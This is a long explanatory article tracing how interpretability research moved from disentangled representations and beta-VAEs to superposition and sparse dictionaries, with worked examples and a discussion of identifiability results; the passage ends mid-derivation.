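# From disentangled units to superposition and sparse dictionaries: how interpretability research changed its view of neural representations

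## What do disentanglement, polysemanticity and superposition mean?

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of lists of numbers, the last of which is its output. Interpretability researchers ask what the lists in between represent. Disentanglement, polysemanticity and superposition describe how meaningful properties of the input relate to individual numbers in the network, called units. A *disentangled* representation keeps different properties separate, usually with one unit for each. A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. *Superposition* means that a network stores more properties than it has units.

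During the 2010s many researchers expected a good representation to be disentangled. Studies of trained networks then found many polysemantic units, and superposition became a leading explanation for them. Since 2023 much of the effort has gone into separating the superposed properties with a *sparse dictionary*, a large set of directions from which each input uses only a few. Disentanglement, polysemanticity and superposition describe different things. A unit can be polysemantic, for instance, in a network with no superposition.

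### Units, directions and bases

A layer of a network has a fixed number of *units*, and each unit takes a value for each input. These values, in order, make up the layer's *activation vector*. If a layer has two units, with values 3 and 1, its activation vector is (3, 1), a point in a plane. Layers in real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so their activation vectors are points in a space with that many dimensions.

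Suppose the layer represents two properties of animals in photographs: how striped and how furry they are. In the simplest arrangement, the first unit measures stripes and the second measures fur. Stripes then have the direction (1, 0) and fur has the direction (0, 1), so an animal with stripes of strength 3 and fur of strength 1 produces 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

Suppose stripes instead have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and fur has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which are the old directions rotated by about 53 degrees. The same animal now produces 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3). Each unit now mixes stripes and fur, but no information is lost. We can recover a property by multiplying the activation vector entry by entry with that property's direction and adding the results (the *dot product*): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 for stripes, and −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 1 for fur. Describing the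 same points with a new set of axes is called a *change of basis*. This one is a rotation, so it preserves lengths and angles.

Whether the original axes are worth interpreting depends on the rest of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of much of the current vocabulary, gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse matrix before the next set of weights, the model computes exactly the same thing using completely different axes, so there is no reason to expect the axes to mean anything. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

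Many layers, however, apply an activation function to each unit separately, and this breaks the symmetry. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero. In the first arrangement, an animal with fur of strength 1 and no stripes gives (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. In the rotated arrangement, it gives (−0.8, 0.6), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.6). The dot products are then 0.36 for fur and 0.48 for stripes, instead of 1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture makes special in this way a *privileged basis*, and they reserve the word *neuron* for its directions. A privileged basis can encourage features to line up with units during training, but it does not guarantee that they will.

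Each field has its own name for these properties. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) list sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts as terms for much the same thing. Two of these terms matter most here. A *factor of variation* is a property of the data that varies between examples and helps to generate them, such as the lighting of a scene. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents.

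Neither "factor" nor "feature" has a settled definition. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, says it is not obvious what the underlying factors are, and suggests that they might be whatever one can control separately. Elhage and colleagues loosely define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Their definition also keeps the old hope of one neuron per feature, but applies it to a larger network that nobody has trained. They considered two other definitions. Any function of the input is too broad, since it would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". Any property that humans understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry nobody has described yet.

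### Sixteen items, three codes

In 1989, Thorpe devised an example for a discussion of coding in the brain. It has four shapes in four colours, sixteen items in all, and units that are either on or off. Elhage and colleagues also use it, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, works through it at length.

Using one unit per item takes sixteen units: one for red triangles, one for red squares, and so on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a *local* representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986). It is very flexible, though it looks wasteful. The layer can represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusing which color belongs to which shape. A neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of these units, so it can pick out any set of items, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

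For four shapes and four colours, a code with one unit per shape and one per colour needs eight units, two of which are on for any item. A weighted sum of these units can no longer pick out the criss-cross set of circles and triangles. A red circle shown with a blue square switches on the same four units as a red square shown with a blue circle. But the code generalises, since a fifth colour needs only one extra unit, where the local code would need four.

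A binary code needs only four units to represent the sixteen items, because four on-off values have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, but no unit stands for anything one could name. If the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, a weighted sum of the units generally cannot pick out a colour or a shape. The layer also cannot represent two items at once, because the sixteen items use every pattern and any mixture of two patterns already belongs to some item.

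Olah argues that the step from sixteen units to eight and the step from eight to four use different strategies, rather than just making the code steadily more "distributed". The eight-unit code uses *composition*, describing items by independent features that combine. The four-unit code uses superposition, treating each coloured shape as a separate feature again and representing sixteen features on four units. There is a trade-off between the strategies because both use the same limited set of patterns. A layer of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns, which can represent either *m* features that combine freely or up to 2ᵐ items that never occur together. The strategies can be mixed when features are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, because the patterns for combinations of many features then go unused.

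A *linear probe*, a weighted sum that a researcher fits to predict some property, would easily detect "red" in the local code by adding up the four units for red items. Olah thinks it would be wrong to conclude that the code has a "red" feature. A probe can therefore predict a property that is not one of the network's own building blocks.

### Four properties, from weakest to strictest

Elhage and colleagues arrange the possibilities as four conditions on a representation, each stricter than the one before.

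1. It is *decomposable* if one can describe it in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features.
2. It is *linear* if each feature *i* has a direction *Wᵢ*, and features with strengths *x₁*, *x₂* and so on produce the activation vector *x₁W₁* + *x₂W₂* + …
3. It is *free of superposition* if the matrix *WᵀW* is invertible, where *W* has the feature directions as its columns. This holds exactly when no direction is a weighted sum of the others, so it always fails when features outnumber dimensions.
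4. It is *axis-aligned* if every feature direction lies along a single unit. This condition makes sense only in a privileged basis. If each direction involves just a few units, the representation is partly aligned.

They suspect that the first two conditions hold widely in neural networks and that the last two hold only sometimes. The second condition is the *linear representation hypothesis*.

Strict disentanglement, in which each factor has its own unit, is at the top of this scale. Bengio's looser definition requires that a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, predict each factor, ideally from only a few elements. A rotated code in a layer of a thousand units can meet the requirement perfectly but miss the ideal, because each factor may depend on all thousand units. "Disentangled" therefore covers a range of the scale, and some disagreements about whether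 a representation qualifies arise because writers use different definitions.

Superposition is a failure of the third condition. Polysemanticity goes with a failure of the fourth, and it is a property of units, whereas superposition is a property of directions. If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to two or more features. But polysemantic units don't imply superposition, as the stripes and fur example shows. In the rotated arrangement, the first unit rises with stripes and falls with fur, and the second rises with both, so both units are polysemantic. Yet there are only two features in two dimensions, at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a 45-degree rotation. Olah calls rotated codes a trivial kind of distributed representation,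 since the geometry has not changed. Rotation still matters to someone looking at single neurons, because a layer full of polysemantic neurons could result from either superposition or a rotation.

| Feature directions in a two-unit layer | Directions at right angles? | *WᵀW* invertible? | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | yes | both monosemantic |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | yes | yes | both polysemantic |
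| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | no | yes | first polysemantic, second monosemantic |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | not all | no | both polysemantic |

The definitions give different results for the third row, where the two directions overlap but there is no superposition by the matrix test. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) introduced a different definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt in their survey. Under it, a set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can read every feature back to a chosen accuracy. A skewed pair can qualify. Requiring every feature to be readable also rules out a case that counts as superposition under the matrix test, in which the layer ignores a feature. That feature's direction is all zeros, which makes *WᵀW* non-invertible although the layer stores nothing extra.

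The newer definition also separates *linear* superposition, where a linear decoder is enough, from *non-linear* superposition, where it is not. Shi and colleagues illustrate non-linear superposition with two features on a single unit. Each feature is independently present with probability *p*; the unit takes the value +1 for the first alone, −1 for the second alone, and 0 for neither or both. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU, which takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, is wrong only when both are present. It explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when *p* is 0.05. How much a layer stores therefore depends partly on the decoder, and a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

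### Two research programmes

Research on disentanglement is mostly about building representations. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe an image as the product of light sources, shapes and materials, which interact in ways that make them hard to separate. For example, a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They want a network to learn to separate these factors from large amounts of unlabelled data, while discarding as little information as possible. *Invariant* features, by contrast, ignore whatever does not matter for the task at hand. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of a photograph of a face, which mixes identity with expression. A representation that separates the two could be used to recognise either. Later work concentrated on generative models, networks that produce data from a short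 code whose entries are called *latents*. Methods such as beta-VAE changed the training to make each latent follow one factor. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, this research tried to impose a privileged basis on a space that often has none by default.

The work that produced the theory of superposition starts with a network already trained to classify images or predict text, without any requirement that its units be legible, and researchers try to work out what it has learned. They usually have no list of true factors to check their answer against. This work shares hardly any of its method with the first programme, and most of its motivating examples came from elsewhere too. Elhage and colleagues discuss disentanglement as related work and say that other cases prompted their investigation. Researchers in both programmes expected each unit to represent one feature. Elhage and colleagues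 open with an "ideal" image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve and another only for a dog's snout, and then report that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

Researchers partly changed their minds in moving from disentangled units to superposition, but the move was largely a shift of attention from one research programme to another. Researchers in the second programme encountered the first's expectation in networks that nobody had designed to satisfy it. Elhage and colleagues conjecture a link between the two but do not test it. Disentanglement research often assumes that a small number of important variables explains the data. If a great many rare and individually unimportant features matter collectively, a generative model may do better by superposing them, which would make it hard to disentangle. Sparsity was also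 part of the earlier programme. Bengio and colleagues listed among their general assumptions about the world that only a small fraction of the possible factors is relevant to any one observation.

In 2013 Bengio called disentangling probably the most ambitious challenge facing deep learning. Elhage and colleagues date the first methods that needed no labels to around 2016, and in 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that such methods cannot succeed without inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model or the data. Meanwhile, other researchers were applying sparse codes to the vectors inside language models. Klindt and colleagues trace that work through word embeddings in 2015 and 2018 to the language model BERT in 2021. In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, which earlier interpretability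 papers had only conjectured. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) included a note on using dictionary learning to address superposition. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries, to a transformer later that year and to a large language model in 2024. In March 2025 Klindt and colleagues connected these methods to the older theory of when data determine their latent factors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* was still revising the definition of superposition in March 2026, and in September 2026 Shi and colleagues reported that nobody had yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model is due to superposition rather than other causes.

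## Why was one unit per factor expected?

The expectation came from an argument about efficient learning. Bengio and colleagues assumed that data have several separate causes, or factors, and that what a learner finds out about one mostly holds when the others change. For example, a set of pictures might show a shape at 1,024 positions, in 40 orientations and six sizes. If one number in the representation gives the size, a classifier for "large" needs only a threshold on that number. If the representation mixes size with position and orientation, the classifier may need examples from many of the 245,760 combinations. Separating the factors should therefore let a network learn a new task from fewer examples.

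They also expected it to help with transfer, because different tasks often depend on overlapping sets of factors. They cited two 2011 transfer-learning contests, both won by representation-learning methods. The contests showed that learned representations transfer well, but not that separated factors were the reason. A third hope was interpretability. If each number tracks one factor, a person can read off what the network represents. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the field's motives, along with filtering out nuisance factors and answering counterfactual questions.

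None of this strictly requires one unit per factor. A linear classifier can read size from a rotated code as well as from one whose units align with the factors. Bengio and colleagues expected some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need a group of numbers, and they left open which training objective would separate the factors. The requirement of one latent per factor came with the generative models of the next few years.

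### The variational autoencoder and beta

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), is a pair of networks that compress an input and rebuild it. The encoder turns an image *x* into a mean *μᵢ* and a noise level *σᵢ* for each latent *i*. The model then draws a value *zᵢ* = *μᵢ* + *σᵢε*, where *ε* is random noise from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, put an adjustable weight *β* in front of one term of the training objective, which became

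E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − *β* · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

Training maximizes the average of this quantity over the images. Setting *β* to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and the version with other values is called beta-VAE.

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws of *z*.

The second term is a penalty. *q*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution of latent values that the encoder produces for this image, and *p*(*z*) is the *prior*, a fixed distribution in which every latent is an independent standard Gaussian. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *q*(*z*|*x*) is from *p*(*z*). For one latent it equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²), which is zero when *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, because the latent is then pure noise and carries no information about the image. A latent with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1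 has a divergence of about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). With *β* = 4 the penalty is about 15.2, so using the latent improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

Higgins and colleagues drew on neuroscience to justify a larger *β*, in particular the idea that the visual system removes redundancy and looks for statistically independent components. They expected a tighter limit on information, together with a prior whose latents are independent, to have the same effect. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) later proposed a mechanism. It treats each latent as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information it can carry. When the limit is tight, the codes of different images overlap and the decoder sometimes confuses them. These errors do least harm if images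 with neighbouring codes look alike, so training favours a smooth code. The paper's example uses pictures of a blurry dot that vary only in the dot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, with sudden jumps, while a beta-VAE with *β* = 150 used two latents and had no such jumps.

A smooth code can still be rotated, so smoothness alone doesn't explain alignment. Burgess and colleagues suggested that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. For instance, drawing a shape a few pixels off adds more error than getting its size slightly wrong, so the model should record position more precisely than size. But the encoder sets the noise separately for each latent, with no correlations between latents, so it can give two factors different precision only by putting them on different latents.

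For example, suppose the noise level can be at most 0.1 for position but 0.5 for size, and each latent has a total standard deviation of 1, noise included. The aligned code has a penalty of about 2.3 nats for position and 0.7 for size, or 3.0 in total. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, both latents carry some of the position, so both need noise as low as 0.1 to encode it as precisely. The penalty rises to about 4.5 nats, and a larger *β* gives this difference more weight.

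Burgess and colleagues tested part of this by giving a simplified model the true factors and slowly raising its information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. It added size at around 6 nats, and shape and orientation later. This shows that factors differ in value, but not that a network would separate them, because the model received them already separated. The model also always split its early capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. When two factors matter equally, the argument from unequal precision gives no reason for the latents to align with them, although Higgins and colleagues found that position latents very often aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes.

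Giving each latent its own independent noise also causes a problem, because independent causes can become dependent once we observe their effect. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a burglar alarm makes you fear a burglary, but you relax when you hear of a small earthquake nearby, even though burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. An encoder with uncorrelated noise cannot represent this trade-off between explanations. In *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved that raising *β* never improves the reconstruction term at the optimum. In a linear model with independent sources, they found that an intermediate *β* recovered the sources best. If the decoder is fixed and only the encoder learns, the best *β* for inferring the latents is 1, as in an ordinary VAE.

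### Hearts, ovals and squares

In their 2016 experiment, Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE with ten latents and *β* = 4 on 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of a heart, an oval or a square. There was one picture for every combination of shape, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations, and the VAE was trained without labels for these factors. It used five latents. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two followed rotation. The other five stayed at pure noise. With *β* = 0, which removes the penalty, the latents mixed the factors.

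The two rotation latents behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. They went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, matching each shape's symmetry. This encoding makes sense because a full turn ends where it started, so a single number would have to jump at some point. Still, one of the four factors took two latents even in this showcase. None of the five latents was devoted to shape, and the paper left discrete factors to future work.

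The model also showed some of the generalisation that Bengio and colleagues had hoped for. Higgins and colleagues trained it on about 55% of the pictures, leaving out some combinations of factors, and measured how well it separated the factors in those combinations. It did well with *β* = 4 and much worse with *β* = 0.

A *β* that was too high or too low produced a mixed code, and the best value changed with the number of latents. Sampling the factors more coarsely, so that neighbouring pictures differed more, also made the separation worse. Well-separated codes often gave blurry reconstructions, and the sharpest reconstructions tended to come from mixed codes, so nobody could identify the models with well-separated codes by looking at their reconstructions. The reported scores were also selective, because Higgins and colleagues trained each model ten times, scored every run three times and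 discarded the lower half of the thirty scores.

### Penalising dependence directly

Raising *β* does two things at once. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sets out:

average KL = I(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

I(*x*; *z*) is the *mutual information* between image and code, or how much we can learn about one from the other. In the second part, *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and matching it to the prior makes the latents independent. In making the latents independent, beta-VAE also discards information about the image.

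Kim and Mnih tried to avoid this drawback with FactorVAE, in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018). They kept the ordinary VAE objective and subtracted a penalty on the *total correlation*, KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *q*(*z₁*)*q*(*z₂*)…), which is zero exactly when the latents are independent across the dataset. Since they could not compute it directly, they trained a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each latent's value comes from a different image. The more easily the network can distinguish the two kinds of code, the more the latents depend on each other. Chen, Li and colleagues independently proposed an equivalent penalty in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018). Their beta-TCVAE estimates it from each training batch, without a second network. The penalty was still in use in 2024, when *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*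 added it to a model whose latents take discrete values.

InfoGAN, from 2016, builds on a different kind of model, a generative adversarial network. One network turns random codes into images, and a second tries to tell these from real ones. InfoGAN adds a reward for high mutual information between a few chosen entries of the code and the resulting image, so that these entries have visible effects. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih cite InfoGAN to argue that reducing the information latents carry about the image may be unnecessary, though they note in a footnote that the two models measure information over different distributions. They also caution that low total correlation is not enough, because latents that ignored the image entirely would also be independent.

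### How to score disentanglement

Comparing these methods required a numerical score, and the common scores all rely on knowing the true factors. The first scores use classifiers. The BetaVAE score takes pairs of images that share one factor and differ in the others, and uses a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from the differences between their codes. The FactorVAE score takes a group of images that share one factor, finds the latent that varies least across the group, and predicts the shared factor from that latent by majority vote. This fixes a corner case in the BetaVAE score.

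Chen and colleagues proposed the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which needs no classifier. For each factor, it takes the mutual information between the factor and each latent, divides by the factor's entropy so that 1 means complete information, and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. If the top two latents have values of 0.9 and 0.1 for size, the gap is 0.8. If both have 0.5, the gap is 0. MIG is the average gap over all factors.

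The mutual information gap rewards representing each factor with a single latent. A perfect sine-and-cosine code for an angle scores about 0, since both latents are equally informative. But the gap does not measure whether a latent encodes only one factor. Suppose one latent takes four values, one for each combination of two on-off factors, and the other latents carry no information. The first latent fully determines both factors, so the gap is 1 for each of them, even though the latent is polysemantic.

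DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, detects that case. It trains a predictor for each factor, measures how important each latent is to each prediction, and then checks how concentrated each latent's importance is. A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The four-valued latent would score 0, and a sine-and-cosine pair that encodes nothing else would score 1. So two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of codes in opposite orders. In practice, though, Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI ranked trained models very similarly, as did the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, but agreement among the scores varied by dataset.

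Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's code and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They cautioned that this result covers one simple task and models that often failed to disentangle the factors, but they knew of no earlier work that convincingly showed a practical benefit of disentanglement.

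### Single neurons in the monkey brain

The best evidence for one unit per factor outside machine learning comes from *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* by Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021). They used existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques looking at 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons lie in face patch AM, a small region of the visual cortex that responds to faces. The researchers trained beta-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs and then predicted each neuron's firing from the latents. Their *alignment* score is high when the prediction for a neuron relies mainly on one latent.

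Beta-VAE scored higher than every other model tested, including an ordinary VAE, a large face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces that had been the standard in the field. Its score did not differ significantly from the score that small groups of the real neurons got when compared with the whole population. Across 400 beta-VAEs, the better a model disentangled the faces, the better it matched the neurons (a correlation of 0.96). The team also used the activity of just 12 neurons to reconstruct faces that the model had never seen, while the closest alternatives needed 27 and 30 neurons.

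They then replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and the alignment dropped sharply. This result is the most relevant to single units, because a method that compares only total information would not detect such a change. The drop suggests that the brain's own axes matter. However, each artificial neuron was a weighted average of the real ones with only positive weights, which blends them far more heavily than a rotation would.

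The match covers only part of the population. For about 10% of the neurons, a single latent explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the handcrafted model. The example model in the paper had 11 informative latents, which the researchers agree is too few to describe faces fully. They blame the dataset, in which all the photographs were grey, cropped, frontal views without strong expressions, and report that a more suitable one at least doubled the number. The latents were also not always easy to name. When 300 people chose a label for each from 17 options, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular one, against about 12% by chance. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a later study of the human face network, reports that its learned dimensions seemed to miss fine details such as the size and spacing of the eyes, which earlier work had found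 in the monkey face patches. The macaque study makes disentangling a plausible goal for this part of the brain, as the researchers claim, but it cannot show whether the brain learns that way.

### What the expectation assumed

The training objectives, the test images and the scores rested on much the same assumptions about the world:

1. A few factors explain the data. The shapes had four continuous factors and the model had ten latents, so it never had to choose which factors to represent or make two of them share.
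2. The factors are independent. The prior treats them this way, and the shapes dataset contains every combination exactly once. Higgins and colleagues also tried an "amoeba" whose four arms changed length in linked pairs, and the model learned a latent for each pair (plus one that acted as a switch) instead of one for each arm. That is right if the pairs are the real causes, but the same pressure could merge two real causes that usually occur together. And independence alone does not single out the true factors, as Locatello and colleagues proved.
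3. Each factor varies in most inputs. Every picture of a shape has a position, a size and an angle. A standard Gaussian prior suits properties like these, but makes no special allowance for one that is absent from nearly every image. For such sparse factors, Bengio and colleagues had suggested priors with a peak at zero.
4. Each factor fits on one latent. The angle of a heart already did not, and some later definitions let a factor occupy a whole subspace.

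## Can the factors be recovered from data alone?

The factors cannot be recovered from data alone without further assumptions. An unsupervised method has only a collection of inputs, such as images, and no labels for the factors behind them. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of independent factors there is another set, in which each factor is a mixture of all the original ones, that produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies. The images therefore provide no basis for choosing between the two sets.

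### Two sets of factors, one set of images

The simplest case has two independent factors, *z₁* and *z₂*, each a standard Gaussian, and a decoder that turns each pair of values into an image. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

*z₁′* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)/√2 and *z₂′* = (*z₂* − *z₁*)/√2.

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *z₂* and *z₁*, which is zero. Because the new coordinates are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. But raising *z₁* by 1 raises *z₁′* by about 0.71 and lowers *z₂′* by about 0.71, so each new coordinate mixes both factors.

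A second decoder could undo the rotation and then apply the first decoder. It would produce the same images from the new coordinates, equally often. A representation that follows *z₁* and *z₂* is perfectly disentangled if the first model generated the data and completely entangled if the second did. More data would not show which model generated it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even simple methods find the right answer given unlimited examples.

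Rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged because it forms a round cloud with no preferred axes. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be in the middle. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), an older technique for separating mixed signals, uses this kind of dependence to find the right axes. It succeeds when the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian.

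The clue disappears once nonlinear maps are allowed. The proof by Locatello and colleagues turns any independent factors with a probability density into Gaussians, rotates them, and turns them back:

1. Replace each factor's value by its cumulative probability, the share of values that lie below it. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each result by the standard Gaussian value with the same cumulative probability.
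3. Rotate, or apply any other orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose two uniform factors start at (0.5, 0.5), and the first moves to 0.84 while the second stays fixed. The 45-degree rotation leaves the starting point unchanged. The point (0.84, 0.5) has Gaussian values of about (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, −0.71), or (0.76, 0.24) on the uniform scale. Changing only the first factor therefore changes both new coordinates, even though the new pair is also uniformly distributed over the same square.

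In general, let *z* have *d* > 1 independent entries with density *p*(*z*) = *p*(*z₁*)*p*(*z₂*)…*p*(*z_d*). There are infinitely many one-to-one maps *f* from the possible values of *z* onto themselves such that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, while ∂*fᵢ*/∂*zⱼ* ≠ 0 for every *i* and *j* almost everywhere, so every new coordinate responds to every old factor. There are infinitely many because infinitely many matrices are suitable for step 3.

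Specialists had reason to expect this, and Locatello and colleagues called their result "perhaps unsurprising". Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that ICA has no unique solution when the mixing can be nonlinear. A construction by Darmois from the 1950s shows why. It starts with any two measurements, however dependent, and replaces the first with its cumulative probability and the second with its cumulative probability among cases with the same first value. The resulting numbers are always independent, so finding independent coordinates is not evidence that they are the causes. The 2019 theorem added an explicit alternative set of factors, each of which mixes all the original ones.

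That theorem covers only independent factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that the problem affects any model with a fixed prior, meaning a prior that does not depend on another observed variable. Such a model lacks *identifiability*, which means that the data do not determine its latents, even if we ignore harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

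Disentanglement may still succeed on a particular dataset, but only if the inductive biases of the method match those of the data. The method must select one of the many solutions that fit the data equally well, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one.

### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods in practice. They trained six variants of the VAE, including beta-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, on seven data sets, with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 combinations. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Every model had the same architecture and ten latents, and the researchers rated the results with six disentanglement scores. The data sets all consisted of rendered or staged images with known factors. They were dSprites (the hearts, ovals and squares), three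 altered versions of it, and three collections of objects such as cars and toys.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting. No method was consistently best, although the researchers tested only six preset regularisation strengths for each method and acknowledge that some methods might have done better with others.

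Most of these methods push the sampled latent values towards independence, and stronger regularisation did make those values less dependent. But researchers usually take the encoder's means, without the noise, as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts directly on the covariance of the means.

The scores agreed strongly on dSprites and two of its altered versions and mildly on the other data sets. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each latent depends on at most one factor and did not agree with the other scores. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covers over 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores. It attributes the disagreements both to the differing definitions and to the different ways of estimating the relation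 between factors and latents.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose a good model without labels, which is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use these methods. Because the seed matters so much, it would help to train many models and keep the best, but scoring them requires the true factors, which an unsupervised learner does not have. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the KL term, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement.

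Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to new cases. They picked the setting that scored best for one seed, one score and one data set, trained a model with it from another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. When the score and the data set stayed the same, the reused setting did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with a new data set and to 54.9% with both a new data set and a new score, which is barely better than picking at random. The 80.7% case is of little use because it requires labels for the data one wants to disentangle. Duan and colleagues had meanwhile proposed a heuristic for choosing models whose latents reappear when training starts from other seeds. Locatello and colleagues thought it worth exploring but still regarded the problem as open in 2020.

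### Why beta-VAE often worked anyway

The theorem does not explain why many of beta-VAE's latents followed recognisable factors. If data alone cannot single out the true axes, the latents should have been arbitrary mixtures. Burgess and colleagues had suspected that the cause was the separate noise the encoder adds to each latent. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) proved this for a simplified version of the training problem in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

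With a standard Gaussian prior and no restriction on the encoder, the VAE objective does not change if we rotate the latents and let the decoder undo the rotation. Engineers usually restrict the encoder to uncorrelated noise, probably for computational convenience, and this restriction breaks the symmetry.

To see how, consider a small region of the latent space in which the decoder is roughly linear. Let *cⱼ* be the change in the image when latent *j* increases by one unit. If latent *j* has noise level *σⱼ*, the noise adds an expected squared error of

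*σ₁²*‖*c₁*‖² + *σ₂²*‖*c₂*‖² + …

to the reconstruction. The model cannot simply lower all the noise, because the KL term charges for precision. For latents that carry information, the charge depends mainly on the product of the noise levels, so we can treat that product as a fixed budget. With two latents, the best way to spend the budget is to put less noise on the latent with the larger effect, and the error is then 2‖*c₁*‖‖*c₂*‖*σ₁σ₂*. What remains is to choose the rotation that makes the product ‖*c₁*‖‖*c₂*‖ as small as possible. Rotating the latents changes the lengths of *c₁* and *c₂* and the angle between them, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is never smaller than that area, and equals it only when the two directions are at right angles. The cheapest code is therefore one in which different latents change the image in perpendicular directions.

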